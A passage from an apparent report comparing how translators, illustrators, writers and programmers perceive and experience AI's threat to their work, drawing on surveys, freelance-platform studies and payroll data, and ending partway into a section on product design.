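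**Copywriters.** Romero's argument about mistakes may fit copywriting clients worst, because many of them only need text that is good enough. ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) surveyed 573 British commercial writers in February 2026 and found that 74% use generative AI. The share who rate their concern about AI at 7 out of 10 or higher has nearly doubled in two years. Clients, colleagues or employers require 35% of them to use it, almost twice the share a year earlier.

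Sixty-four percent of respondents said they would press a button that erased generative AI from the world. ProCopywriters gives the 2025 figure as 45% in one place and 54% in another, so the rise was either 19 points or 10. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so it is unclear how much of this is fear for their own income. Some may object on environmental or ethical grounds.

Their pay has not collapsed. The median freelance day rate was £440, up 10% in two years, but a day rate doesn't show how many days clients buy. The median freelancer earned £33,000, equal to only 75 days' pay at that rate, though some freelancers work part-time or charge by the project. Employed copywriters earned a median of £48,000, and only 5% of them were considering going freelance, a sharp drop from earlier surveys. This fits the suggestion from Romero's reader that a salary protects writers. Some evidence from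 outside Britain suggests that freelance writing has suffered more than other freelance work. For example, a Russian study covered by Ионина (2026) in *Злоба пера* found a decline in freelance text work but no comparable fall in marketing or programming.

Gotham Ghostwriters' figures show a similar split between freelancers and employees. Of the 806 respondents who freelanced or worked in small agencies, 45% said AI had reduced demand for their work and 40% said it had reduced their income. Only 10% of those at larger companies and agencies said their organisation had laid off writers in the expectation that AI would make the others more productive. This is compatible with the 43% of all the professionals who knew someone who had lost a job to AI, because many people can know the same dismissed colleague. Among both freelancers and corporate employees, 73% were pessimistic about the next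 five years, even though the freelancers reported far more damage so far.

Technical writers were the least pessimistic group, though they have not ignored AI. In a 2026 survey by The Content Wrangler, a site for people who produce technical documentation, 78% of respondents used AI in production or in experiments. Technical writers may be less pessimistic partly because errors in a manual are expensive, so employers still want someone to check it. Neither survey tested this explanation, but if it is right, Romero's argument about mistakes is still strongest for technical writing.

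### Whether writers who use AI are less afraid

Among the professionals Gotham Ghostwriters surveyed, 82% of those who didn't use AI expected fewer opportunities for writers, compared with 51% of the most advanced users. This seems to contradict Hartley and colleagues' finding that heavier users feel more at risk. The British journalists showed the same pattern as Gotham Ghostwriters' writers, with daily users about as likely to see AI as a large opportunity (45%) as a large threat (48%).

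These surveys asked about a whole profession rather than people's own jobs, which explains part of the difference. Writers who hate AI also avoid it. Every fiction author in the Gotham Ghostwriters survey who didn't use AI thought it unfair to train AI on their work, and only 1% of them called it a positive force for the profession.

The advanced users also had a higher median income, $120,100 compared with $73,400 for non-users. The survey can't show whether AI raised their income or whether better-paid writers had more reason to use it. Even so, 31% of the advanced users who freelanced or worked in small agencies said AI had reduced their income, compared with 44% of the non-users.

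Around a quarter of the professionals in the survey had considered giving up writing or editing because of AI. The share was between 22% and 27% in every group, from people who never used AI to those who used it for almost everything. Writers who use AI more have a much better opinion of it, but using it seems to do little to make them feel safer in their careers. Gotham Ghostwriters plans to publish a second edition of the survey in early 2027, which should show whether that has changed.

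## Programmers and coding agents

Programmers have taken up AI faster than translators, illustrators or writers, and for a long time they seemed the least afraid of it. Only 12% of respondents to Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey*, an annual poll by a question-and-answer site for programmers, believed that AI threatened their job. But most programmers in 2024 used AI to suggest a few lines of code or answer a question, while many now give it whole tasks.

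### From finishing a line to finishing a task

The first AI tool most programmers used was code completion, which works like the suggestions on a phone keyboard. The programmer types the start of a function, the tool suggests the next few lines, and the programmer accepts them with one key or keeps typing. ChatGPT added a second way of working, in which the programmer describes a problem, copies the answer into the project and, if it doesn't work, pastes the error message back into the chat.

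A coding agent does the copying and pasting itself. Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong price when a customer enters two discount codes. The programmer describes the fault in a sentence or two. The agent searches the project for the code that handles discounts, changes it, writes a test in which a customer enters both codes, and runs it. If the test fails, the agent reads the error and changes the code again until the test passes. The programmer then reads the changes and accepts or rejects them. The agent automates the task, even though the programmer checks the result, whereas code completion is augmentation because the programmer still writes the fix.

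Coding agents spread quickly. Stack Overflow's survey (2025) found that 31% of respondents used them at work, 38% had no plans to, and 14% used them daily. In a smaller poll in April 2026, 59% used them, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). People interested in agents may have been more likely to answer that poll, so the real increase could be smaller. By October 2026, 66% of programmers who used AI worked with coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The most popular were Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which began as a completion tool.

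In *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, Greif (2026) reports that respondents to the State of Web Dev AI, a yearly survey of people who build websites, generated 54% of their code with AI in 2026, up from 28% in 2025. Those who generate nearly all their code with AI are now the largest group, up from the second smallest a year earlier.

The 54% probably overstates how much of the work AI does. In *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, a podcast episode about the results, Bos and Tolinski (2026) point out that AI writes far more code than a task needs. Tolinski estimates his own share of AI code at about 90% for that reason. If an agent writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100, the share of AI code rises without any more work getting done.

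Programmers who use agents now type less and spend more of their working day describing tasks and reading and testing code. Among people who use AI daily, 31% spend at least four hours a day with it and another 24% spend two to four hours. Stack Overflow found that developers mostly use it to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to find and fix faults (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where mistakes reach customers at once. Stack Overflow's chief executive says that each programmer "becomes almost a manager of agents". Tolinski finds the work more stressful than writing code by hand because he has less control. Translators who post-edit also spend their days checking a machine's draft, but programmers have more often chosen the machine themselves.

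### How many programmers saw a threat

Stack Overflow asked "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" in 2024 and 2025. Most people quote only the share who said no, which fell from 68% to 64%.

| | 2024, professionals | 2024, people learning to code | 2024, all respondents | 2025, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 69.6% | 57.9% | 68.3% | 63.6% |
| Not sure | 18.7% | 27.1% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
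| Yes | 11.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 15.0% |

The share who saw a threat rose by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, while the share who were unsure rose by less than two. People who stopped saying "no" seem to have moved to "yes" more often than to "unsure", although the survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year.

Stack Overflow's 2026 retrospective probably compares learners in 2024 with all respondents in 2025, so it probably doesn't show whether learners became more worried. It presents the exact 2025 figures as the answers of people learning to code, and concludes that learners' concern stayed flat at 15%. But the 63.6% matches the 64% that Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives for developers in general.

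The job question may also have gone to different groups in the two years. In 2024, 36,328 people answered it, slightly fewer than the roughly 37,600 who had said they used AI tools, so Stack Overflow probably asked only users. In 2025, it also asked non-users at least some of its AI questions. If the job question was one of them, part of the change from 68% to 64% reflects who answered, and it is hard to say whether including non-users raised or lowered the figure.

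The wording of Stack Overflow's question makes respondents less likely to report a threat, because a programmer can think her current job safe and still expect lower pay, fewer vacancies or trouble finding another job if she loses this one. The Society of Authors' question about future income was much easier to say yes to, so its figures for translators and illustrators cannot be compared with Stack Overflow's 12%. When Stack Overflow asked in 2024 which ethical issues around AI mattered most, 34% of respondents picked the replacement of jobs, almost three times the share who saw a threat to their own jobs.

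In 2024 and 2025 programmers also had a practical reason to feel safe, because the tools often failed. About 45% of professionals in 2024 rated AI as bad or very poor at complex tasks, and 66% of respondents in 2025 complained of answers that were almost right. Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, told Tech Brew (2025) that the fall to 64% might show developers becoming "a little bit more wary" as the number of tools grew, and wondering what their job would look like in three to five years.

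### What changed in the 2026 edition

Stack Overflow (2026) gives no figure for the job question in either the overview of its 2026 survey, based on 30,903 responses, or the post announcing the results. It is unclear whether Stack Overflow asked the question again. The 64% that people still quote therefore dates from a time when fewer than a third of respondents used agents.

The headline figures from 2026 are useful, but they measure other things, and some of them can't be compared with earlier years.

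**Attitudes to AI tools.** In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 62% of respondents had a favourable view of using AI at work, compared with 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. Much of the fall between 2024 and 2025 may come from a change in who was asked. The number of answers in 2024 almost exactly equals the number of people who used AI tools or planned to, so Stack Overflow seems to have left out everyone else. In 2025 it included people with no plans to use AI, who made up 16% of respondents. If none of them had a favourable view, then 71% of the rest did (59.7/83.8), about the same as in 2024. The two-point rise since 2025 means little, because the answer options changed slightly in 2026, for example from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable".

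Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Most of this increase comes from new answer options. In 2025 the options ranged from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 the most popular answer, at 48%, was that respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify the output. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose that answer in 2026 and be counted as trusting it.

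**Hours of use.** Stack Overflow's overview states that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but the underlying chart seems to cover only people who use AI daily. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by the training company Ardan Labs, describes the figures that way. It also reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool. Even if all of them used AI daily, only about 67% of respondents would spend at least an hour a day with it (0.83 × 0.81), and the true share must be lower.

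In 2026, about 33% of respondents were not happy at work, 45% were "complacent" and 22% were happy, down from 24% in 2025 but up from 20% in 2024. Stack Overflow links the unhappiness to innovation and uncertainty, but the survey question didn't cover causes, and bad management also makes people unhappy.

The whole series has other limitations. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In 2026 Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so anyone tracking professionals has to use people who mainly write code in their job instead.

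### Newer surveys are less calm

The 7,258 developers who answered the State of Web Dev AI survey were more worried. They ranked job loss as their top concern among general AI risks, ahead of military use (45%) and environmental damage (40%). beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) reproduces the organisers' warning that people who already use and care about AI were more likely to take part.

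This weakens the claim that programmers are calm about AI but doesn't refute it, because the question was about risks in general and so mostly measures society-wide worry. Respondents were also slightly happier with AI than the year before (3.4 out of 5, up from 3.3). Greif, who runs the survey, nevertheless thinks the answers to a separate question on job security show that developers are quite conscious of the threat to their own jobs. He repeats a commenter's point that you can be fired because your boss thinks AI can do your job, even if it can't.

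Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), from the same group of surveys, comes closer to measuring perceived threat. Between July and September 2026, it asked developers how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of the 5,334 who answered, 26% thought this somewhat or very likely, 24% as likely as not, and 50% unlikely. The question doesn't mention AI, so some of the 26% may have been thinking of their health or the economy.

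Even so, 26% is close to the 29.4% of Quebec translators who were thinking of leaving their profession because of AI tools. The questions are different, and expecting to be forced out is arguably more pessimistic than thinking of leaving. Programmers look far calmer than translators in the 2024 figures from Stack Overflow and the Society of Authors, but the gap looks small when the comparison is between the two questions about leaving the profession, from late 2025 and mid-2026.

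Nearly one in ten of the Devographics respondents had been through a layoff within the previous nine months. A similar share of American workers become unemployed over nine ordinary months, at about 1.1% a month. The comparison is rough, since the developers come from many countries and programmers have probably been safer than the average worker in the past. The figure suggests a weak job market but doesn't prove that AI caused the layoffs.

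An average may also hide a split among programmers. About half of the Devographics respondents felt positive about AI and around two fifths felt negative. Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, found a similar split among tech workers in general, with one half more confident than ever thanks to AI and the other half less sure of its value. This fits the May 2026 CNBC poll, in which 37% of technology workers felt less secure in their jobs because of AI. It also fits Hartley and colleagues' finding that programming was modestly more common among the AI tasks of fearful users.

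### Fewer beginners

The best evidence of actual losses concerns young programmers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. They found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its peak in late 2022. Employment of older developers held steady or grew over the same period.

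This fall could have several causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose sharply, which made it more expensive to pay programmers for products that would earn money only years later. The researchers therefore compared workers within the same company. If higher interest rates led a company to cut all its hiring, its young programmers and young receptionists would both be affected, and the comparison would remove the shared effect. This left the 16% relative fall for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. The result also held when the researchers left out computer occupations, so the technology industry alone doesn't explain it.

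The method can't remove the effect of a shock that hit young programmers in particular. A company short of money may stop hiring junior developers first, because they take months to train, but keep hiring receptionists because someone has to answer the phone. This seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern across so many occupations, but it could account for some of the fall among programmers.

Another weakness is that the usual exposure scores rest on judgements made in 2023, before agents existed. A 2026 study that updates the scores with each generation of models finds about 8% fewer workers under 30 for each standard deviation of exposure (the typical distance between an occupation and the average). If the relationship is the same all along the scale, an occupation two standard deviations above another would have about 15% fewer young workers than it otherwise would. This estimate and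 the earlier one both suggest that the loss is concentrated among the young, but they can't be averaged because they use different age groups and scales.

These findings may be consistent with those of Hartley and colleagues, who found no statistically significant rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. Their test covers workers of all ages, and people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. It also tracks moves from employment into unemployment, so it misses graduates who never get a first job.

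### Why people with jobs can stay calm

Companies can shrink a profession without dismissing anyone. A company with 100 programmers might lose a tenth of them each year to retirement or other jobs and replace them with beginners. If it buys coding agents and stops hiring beginners, it will have 90 programmers after one year and 81 after two. If Stack Overflow surveyed those 81, all of them could truthfully say that AI was no threat to their current job. The survey would leave out the beginners the company would otherwise have hired. Surveys of working translators likewise leave out the people who would have filled the 28,000 jobs that never appeared.

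AI may also be replacing beginners' work while helping experienced people with theirs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that language models are good at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and worse at the knowledge people gain from years of practice. The way developers use agents is consistent with this. A senior programmer who knows a system well can give an agent the small, well-defined jobs that used to go to a junior colleague, and can spot a bad answer. Few developers let AI run live systems, where judgement built up over years matters most.

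The idea that experienced workers benefit from this is plausible but untested. If an agent does a junior's work for less money, a company may want more seniors to direct agents, or it may need fewer programmers at both levels.

Experienced workers seem to recognize that AI threatens junior workers more. The Claude users in Anthropic's June 2026 survey, many of whom worked in computing, worried more about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. In Stack Overflow's 2024 figures, 42% of people learning to code either saw AI as a threat or were unsure, compared with 30% of professionals. Many learners presumably had no programming job to lose, so the question fits them badly and their answers may understate their fear.

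The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who work in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in 2026. The company takes this as a sign that agents let developers set up on their own. In its post announcing the results, it also says that about the same share as before described themselves as freelancers, contractors or self-employed, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Some of it may come from a change in how people understood the question, and some of the new one-person companies may belong to people who couldn't find a job.

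### Whether programmers underrated the threat

Most programmers with jobs did not see AI as a threat to those jobs, and until at least mid-2025 they were mostly right. Employment of experienced developers had not fallen, even though programmers use AI more than almost anyone and have the highest observed exposure of any occupation. Only 12% to 15% saw a threat, which does not suggest panic, and the payroll evidence suggests that programmers as a group were not complacent either.

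Programmers seem to have underrated the threat to their profession, or at least the question gave them no way to express it. The number of young developers fell by almost 20%, more than most of the losses that economists have been able to measure in the other three professions, while most programmers were saying that AI was no threat to them. The fall should matter to experienced programmers too, because those who have to find a new job enter the same weak market as beginners, and a company that has learned to work without juniors may try working with fewer seniors.

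The main reason to doubt programmers' calm in 2024 and 2025 is that it depended partly on the tools making mistakes. Agents can run and correct their own code, so they catch some of the errors that made earlier tools frustrating, and within about a year developers have handed them a large share of their work. Programmers seem to have noticed, judging by the share who expect to be forced out of the career and by web developers ranking job loss as their top concern. The payroll evidence on experienced developers mostly predates this change. Whether their employment has fallen since then would help show whether the 64% or the more worried programmers of 2026 judged the threat better.

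## Differences between the professions that could explain the gap

The four professions differ in how people earn their money, who pays them and whose name goes on the work. Any of these differences could make people in one profession more afraid of AI than people in another.

| | Translators | Illustrators | Writers | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of employment | Mostly freelance, paid by the word | Mostly freelance, paid by the commission | Royalties for novelists, fees or salaries for copywriters, often salaries for journalists and technical writers | Mostly salaried |
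| Who buys the work | Agencies, companies, publishers | Publishers, magazines, advertisers | Publishers, readers, companies, newspapers | Employers, some direct clients |
| How easily the buyer can check it | Hard, since the buyer often can't read one of the languages | Easy, at a glance | Easy for style, harder for facts | Fairly easy, by running it, though some faults stay hidden |
| Credit to a named person | Rare outside literary translation | Common in books and magazines, rare in stock images | Usual for novelists and journalists, rare for copywriters and technical writers | Rare |
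| Realised loss | 36% had lost work, January 2024 | 46% had lost work, 2026 | 39% of novelists had lost income, early 2025 | Developers aged 22 to 25 almost 20% below their 2022 peak, July 2025; older developers steady |
| Latest perceived threat | 29% thinking of leaving because of AI, late 2025 | 78% expected harm to their income, January 2024 | 85% of novelists expected lower income, early 2025 | 26% expected to be forced out of the career within five years, mid-2026 |

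Buyers can easily check both illustrations and programs, since a publisher can judge a picture at a glance and an employer can run the code. Yet illustrators were among the most fearful in 2024 and programmers were the least fearful, so ease of checking does not explain the gap by itself.

### Loss already suffered

People may fear AI in proportion to what they have lost to it. If so, translators and illustrators should be the most afraid, writers somewhat less and experienced programmers least. The table seems to fit this pattern, but its row on realised loss mixes lost commissions, lost income and payroll counts. Studies of online freelance marketplaces come closest to a common measure, because clients there buy writing, pictures, code and translations in the same way.

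Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, grouped about 1.4 million job posts from a global platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023, by the skills that clients asked for. They compared work that AI might do with work they considered manual (data entry, audio services and video services). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing posts had fallen by 30% relative to manual work, and posts for software, websites and apps by 21%. After the main image generators came out, graphic design posts fell by 18% and 3D modelling by 16%. They left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it.

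The comparison group is a weak point. Data entry keyers have one of the highest scores on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, so ChatGPT may have reduced demand for data entry as well. If it did, the true declines were larger than estimated.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found much smaller effects in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. They followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who sold writing services took 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than those in less affected occupations. Designers and artists took 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less after the image generators arrived. The paper gives no estimate for programmers.

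Differences in method help explain why Demirci and colleagues found a fall of 30% while Hui and colleagues found a fall of 2%. Demirci and colleagues counted posts, and as few as a quarter of the posts in their data led to a hire, so some of the missing posts would never have given anyone work. Hui and colleagues had only five months of data after ChatGPT's release. They could also see only profiles still active in April 2023, so their figures leave out freelancers who had already given up.

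Two other early studies cover translation. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 3 million job posts from 2021 to 2023 into 116 skill groups. Posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23% relative to work that language models barely affect, and posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59%. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compared translators and web developers with freelancers in construction design. After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9% fewer jobs and earned 30% less, while web developers accepted 6% more jobs and earned 67% more. The earnings figures are probably less reliable than the job counts, because freelancers in both groups took a job in only about one month in five, and percentage changes are hard to measure when most months have no earnings.

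All four studies end in 2023, so they are early evidence. The newest study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), is by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork. It reports each category's share of Upwork's job posts in the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| Change after AI | Writing | Images | Code | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues, posts, to July 2023 | −30% | −18% (graphic design) | −21% | left out |
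| Hui and colleagues, jobs per freelancer, to April 2023 | −2% | −2.1% | not measured | not measured separately |
| Qiao and colleagues, jobs per freelancer, to October 2023 | no figure here | no figure here | +6% (web development) | −9% |
| Chin and colleagues, share of posts, 2025 to 2026 | 1.84% to 1.27% (content writing) | 1.24% to 1.10% (art and illustration) | up 2.27 points (mobile), down 1.98 points (web) | not among the 15 largest rises or falls |

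Content writing lost almost a third of its share in a year, and art and illustration lost about a ninth. Translation may have stayed off the list of large falls because most of its decline had already happened. A profession can also lose work without losing share, since the total number of posts on Upwork seems to have fallen between early 2023 and early 2025. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) found that among companies using the expense software Ramp, the share of spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Stevens included only companies that were already hiring freelancers in early 2022, some of which would have stopped anyway, and the figures aren't split by profession.

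Ranking the professions by lost work gives a different order from ranking them by fear of AI. Writing lost the most posts in 2023, yet in the Society of Authors' survey of January 2024 writers were less afraid than illustrators or translators. On one platform, demand for code fell about as much as demand for graphic design, yet few programmers saw a threat. The comparison is imperfect because writing product descriptions on Upwork is different work from writing novels, and most programmers don't freelance. Past losses probably explain much of the translators' fear and much of the calm among experienced programmers. They don't explain why illustrators were as afraid as translators, since fewer illustrators had lost work by January 2024.

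### Freelance piecework and salaries

Freelancers agree a new price for each job, so a client who thinks AI has made the work cheaper can offer less next time. To save money on staff, an employer has to cut a salary or dismiss someone. Translators and illustrators, who often freelance, should therefore be the most afraid, along with novelists and freelance copywriters, while staff journalists, technical writers and programmers should be less worried.

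Katell, Aitken and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Industries and GenAI*, asked freelancers and employees the same questions. Their project, CREAATIF, surveyed 283 British creative workers in 2024 and held workshops with 52 freelancers. About 77% of the survey respondents were freelancers and 22% (62 people) were employees.

| Because of generative AI | Freelancers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Pay has got worse | 61% | 30% |
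| Terms and conditions have got worse | 47% | 27% |
| Job security has improved | 5% | 16% |
| Productivity has improved | 27% | 46% |

The 30% figure is based on only 62 employees and could be off by about eleven points either way, but the gap in pay is too large to be chance. Freelancers and employees may also work in different trades, and the published comparison doesn't adjust for that.

Workshop participants described signing contracts that let a client train AI on their work, because they couldn't afford to turn the job down. One voice actor asked a company to accept clauses about AI. The company said it wouldn't clone or sell the actor's voice but refused to sign, and eventually stopped replying. Many participants thought AI was making old contract problems worse rather than creating new ones. In the survey, the most common answer was that AI had largely not changed how clients commission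 work, though 15% said they now kept less of the revenue.

Freelancers also seem to be losing some of the protection of a good reputation. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) used Upwork contracts to measure how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predict client demand. Since ChatGPT's release, profiles have mattered less and price has mattered more in the categories most exposed to AI. Hui and colleagues also found that a strong record didn't protect freelancers, and that the best ones may even have lost more.

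Piecework explains losses from AI better than it explains pessimism about it. The freelance writers in Gotham Ghostwriters' survey reported far more damage than the corporate employees, but both groups were equally pessimistic. A salary may make people feel safer in their own job without making them more hopeful about their trade. This would help explain why relatively few programmers reported a threat in Stack Overflow's survey, which covered only their current job. But piecework doesn't always lead to losses, as with the freelance web developers who gained work in 2023.

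### Demand that grows when output gets cheaper

Lower prices can create more work if buyers order enough extra. Suppose AI lets a programmer build a website in half the time, and the price halves too. If clients then order three times as many websites, programmers have 50% more work (3 × 0.5). If clients order only one and a half times as many, programmers have 25% less (1.5 × 0.5).

Companies nearly always have more software they would like to build, so programmers should gain as AI makes their work cheaper. Translators should lose, because a company needs a manual translated into German only once, however cheap that becomes. Writers should lose too, because readers have limited time. The effect on illustrators is less clear, since cheap pictures can go into many places that had none before.

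In a model by Qiao and colleagues, each improvement in AI lowers freelancers' costs but also takes away some of their jobs, because clients do them with AI. At first the savings matter more and freelancers benefit. Beyond an "inflection point", the lost jobs matter more and every further improvement hurts. Occupations reach this point at different times and can't go back. To test the model, the researchers compared the effects of ChatGPT's original release and the GPT-4 upgrade on eleven more freelance markets. Some markets that gained from the first release lost from the second, but none went from losing to gaining. This fits the model, although one upgrade is a weak test.

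The 2023 results for translators and web developers fit the demand explanation, but Demirci and colleagues found fewer posts for coding work in the same year. Both findings can be true if clients stopped posting small coding jobs while established developers won bigger ones. Teutloff and colleagues found that the fall in work that AI can replace was concentrated in jobs of one to three weeks, but that demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

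Chin and colleagues see signs of growing demand in recent posts. Fixed-price projects that involve AI have budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, freelancers work about 41% more hours on AI-related projects, at an hourly rate only about 1.5% higher. The researchers compare this to the rebound effect, in which people use more energy when it gets cheaper. But they compared AI projects with other projects, rather than the same clients before and after AI, so AI projects may just be larger. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers.

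The evidence for illustrators is mixed. On the Chinese commission platform, orders rose as prices fell, but on the large stock-image site the number of images grew much faster than sales. On Upwork, video and animation gained 1.38 points of share while art and illustration lost share. For writers, the self-publishing data show a large increase in the number of books and slower growth in the revenue they share.

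Growing demand is probably one of the better explanations for programmers' calm in 2024. It also means their calm may not last. Web development lost more share on Upwork than any other category between 2025 and 2026, so it may have passed its inflection point. But mobile development gained slightly more than web development lost, so the figures don't show a fall in demand for programmers overall.

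### Craft and a name on the work

People who love making something and put their name on it may see AI as a threat to who they are as well as to their income. If so, illustrators, novelists and literary translators should be the most afraid, and commercial translators, copywriters, technical writers and programmers the least.

Commercial translators are the clearest counterexample to the idea that people fear AI more when their names appear on their work. They are rarely credited, but they have lost more than literary translators and seem at least as afraid. Copywriters rarely get credit either, and 64% of those in ProCopywriters' 2026 survey would erase generative AI from the world if they could.

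Craft seems to explain who refuses to use AI tools. In the survey for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), most artists strongly disliked generative AI and used neither text nor image models. Some had tried early versions and stopped because the results weren't good enough or because they had become more aware of the ethical problems. Clients still sent many of them AI-generated images to work from.

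Programmers can be attached to their craft too, and people in different occupations seem to want much the same things from their work. *Programmers and artists share the same fight against generative AI*, an essay a programmer published in May 2026, calls code art and complains that people who enjoyed writing it are turning into managers. The essayist says the public sympathises with artists but is mostly indifferent to programmers. If this is right, programmers' distress may be easier to miss, because fewer people expect it and fewer surveys cover it.

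AI can also make work less satisfying without making it scarcer. In the CREAATIF survey, 49% of respondents said generative AI had already made their work less meaningful, and 68% expected it to do so in future. Attachment to craft therefore explains dislike of AI better than it explains fear of losing income. Answers to a general survey question about AI will reflect both the dislike and the fear.

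### Career stage

Beginners do much of the simple work that AI takes over first, so they should be more afraid than experienced people in all four professions. A survey that reaches mostly experienced people would then make any profession look less worried than it is.

This seems to hold for programmers, whose job losses have fallen mainly on the youngest. Anthropic found that it also holds for Claude users in general.

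Experience seems to protect people in the other three professions much less. Among CREAATIF respondents with more than 20 years in their field, 71% said AI had reduced their job security, compared with 68% of all respondents, and 62% said it had reduced their pay, compared with 55%. Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely than less experienced ones to leave the market after ChatGPT's release. On Pixiv, the most productive illustrators cut their uploads disproportionately.

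One possible reason comes from Teutloff and colleagues, who found that posts asking for novices fell where AI helps with the work, as in much of programming. Where AI can replace the work, as in writing and translation, posts fell by similar amounts at every level of experience. So a senior programmer can use AI to do a junior's tasks, while a senior translator faces the same competition from AI as a beginner. This is consistent with evidence that new translators struggle to get started, since newcomers and veterans can both lose work. Career stage probably adds to the gap between programmers and the others, because Stack Overflow's figures come mostly from programmers whose experience still protects them.

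### How much of the gap comes from the surveys

Some of the gap may not be real. Unions and trade bodies survey members who have reason to worry, while developer sites survey people who like technology, and the surveys ask different questions. Three quarters of the CREAATIF respondents belonged to a union, mainly because the first version of the survey went out through unions. Our World in Data warns that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see its survey.

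One of the largest gaps is between the 77% of translators who expected AI to harm their income in January 2024 and the 12% of programmers who saw it as a threat to their job that year. A rough calculation shows how much of this 65-point gap could disappear.

Collett's survey of British novelists gives a way to adjust for the wording. It found that 85% expected lower income but only 51% expected AI to replace their work entirely, a ratio of 60%. If the same ratio held for translators, about 46% would have expected to be replaced. If worried translators were also twice as likely as calm ones to answer the survey, the true share would be about 30%. If worried programmers were only half as likely as calm ones to answer Stack Overflow's survey, the true share of worried programmers would be about 22%.

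| | Translators | Programmers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 77% | 12% | 65 points |
| After adjusting for the question | 46% | 12% | 34 points |
| If worried translators were also twice as likely to answer | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| If worried programmers were also half as likely to answer | 30% | 22% | 8 points |

Illustrators, at 78%, would come out almost the same as translators. About half of the gap could therefore come from the wording alone, and most of it could disappear if the samples are also biased. But the response rates are invented, and the adjustment for wording may go too far, because a programmer can see a threat to her job without expecting AI to replace her. The correction for biased samples is the most doubtful step. Hartley and colleagues found that people who use AI at work are more afraid for their own jobs than people who don't, so a survey with too many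 keen users may overstate programmers' fear rather than understate it.

Questions about leaving the profession allow a more direct comparison. The results were similar for Quebec translators (29% in late 2025), developers surveyed by Devographics (26% in mid-2026) and writers surveyed by Gotham Ghostwriters (around a quarter), though the developers' question didn't mention AI. No comparable figure exists for illustrators.

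*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews that put the same questions to 30 people in Bangladesh who freelance on online platforms. Seven of the 11 in design and media (64%) said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, as did five of the nine developers (56%) and four of the nine in marketing and writing (44%). The groups are so small that one or two different answers could reverse the order. The developers were about as likely as the designers to see AI replacing work, which could be because they answered the same questions or because they do the same kind of piecework. The interviews can't separate the two explanations.

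Question wording can't explain differences between people who answered the same survey. In the Society of Authors' survey, translators and illustrators were about 20 points more likely than non-fiction writers to expect harm to their income. In the CREAATIF survey, 86% of the 38 people in translation and language services said AI had reduced their job security, compared with 68% of all respondents. Worried people may have been keener to answer in some trades than in others, but that difference would have to be large to produce gaps of this size. Translators therefore do seem to be more afraid. The gap between programmers and the other professions is probably much smaller than in the headline figures.

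## Whether product design drives the gap

AI companies sell each of the four professions a different kind of product, which may explain part of the gap. People may fear a tool that delivers finished work to their client more than one that helps them inside their own software. An illustrator whose publisher generates a book cover loses the commission without using the generator, while a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code still builds the program.

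If product design drives the gap, companies could reduce some of the fear by packaging the same AI models differently. At present they may be adding to it. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) uses trends in patents to argue that companies design workplace AI mainly to take over human tasks, despite decades of research on tools that support people.

### Five design choices and four products

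The hypothesis involves several choices that a company makes when it turns a model into a product:

- how much the tool produces at once, from the next word to a whole book
- whether it works inside the worker's own software or outside it
- whether the customer is the worker or the worker's client
- who checks the result
- whether the people whose work trained the tool can refuse or get paid

The table compares a code editor (first with completion, then with agents), a translator's workbench, a text-to-image generator and a chatbot. The workbench is software that shows a translator each sentence beside a suggestion from a translation memory or a machine translation system.

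| | Code completion | Coding agent | Translator's workbench | Image generator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
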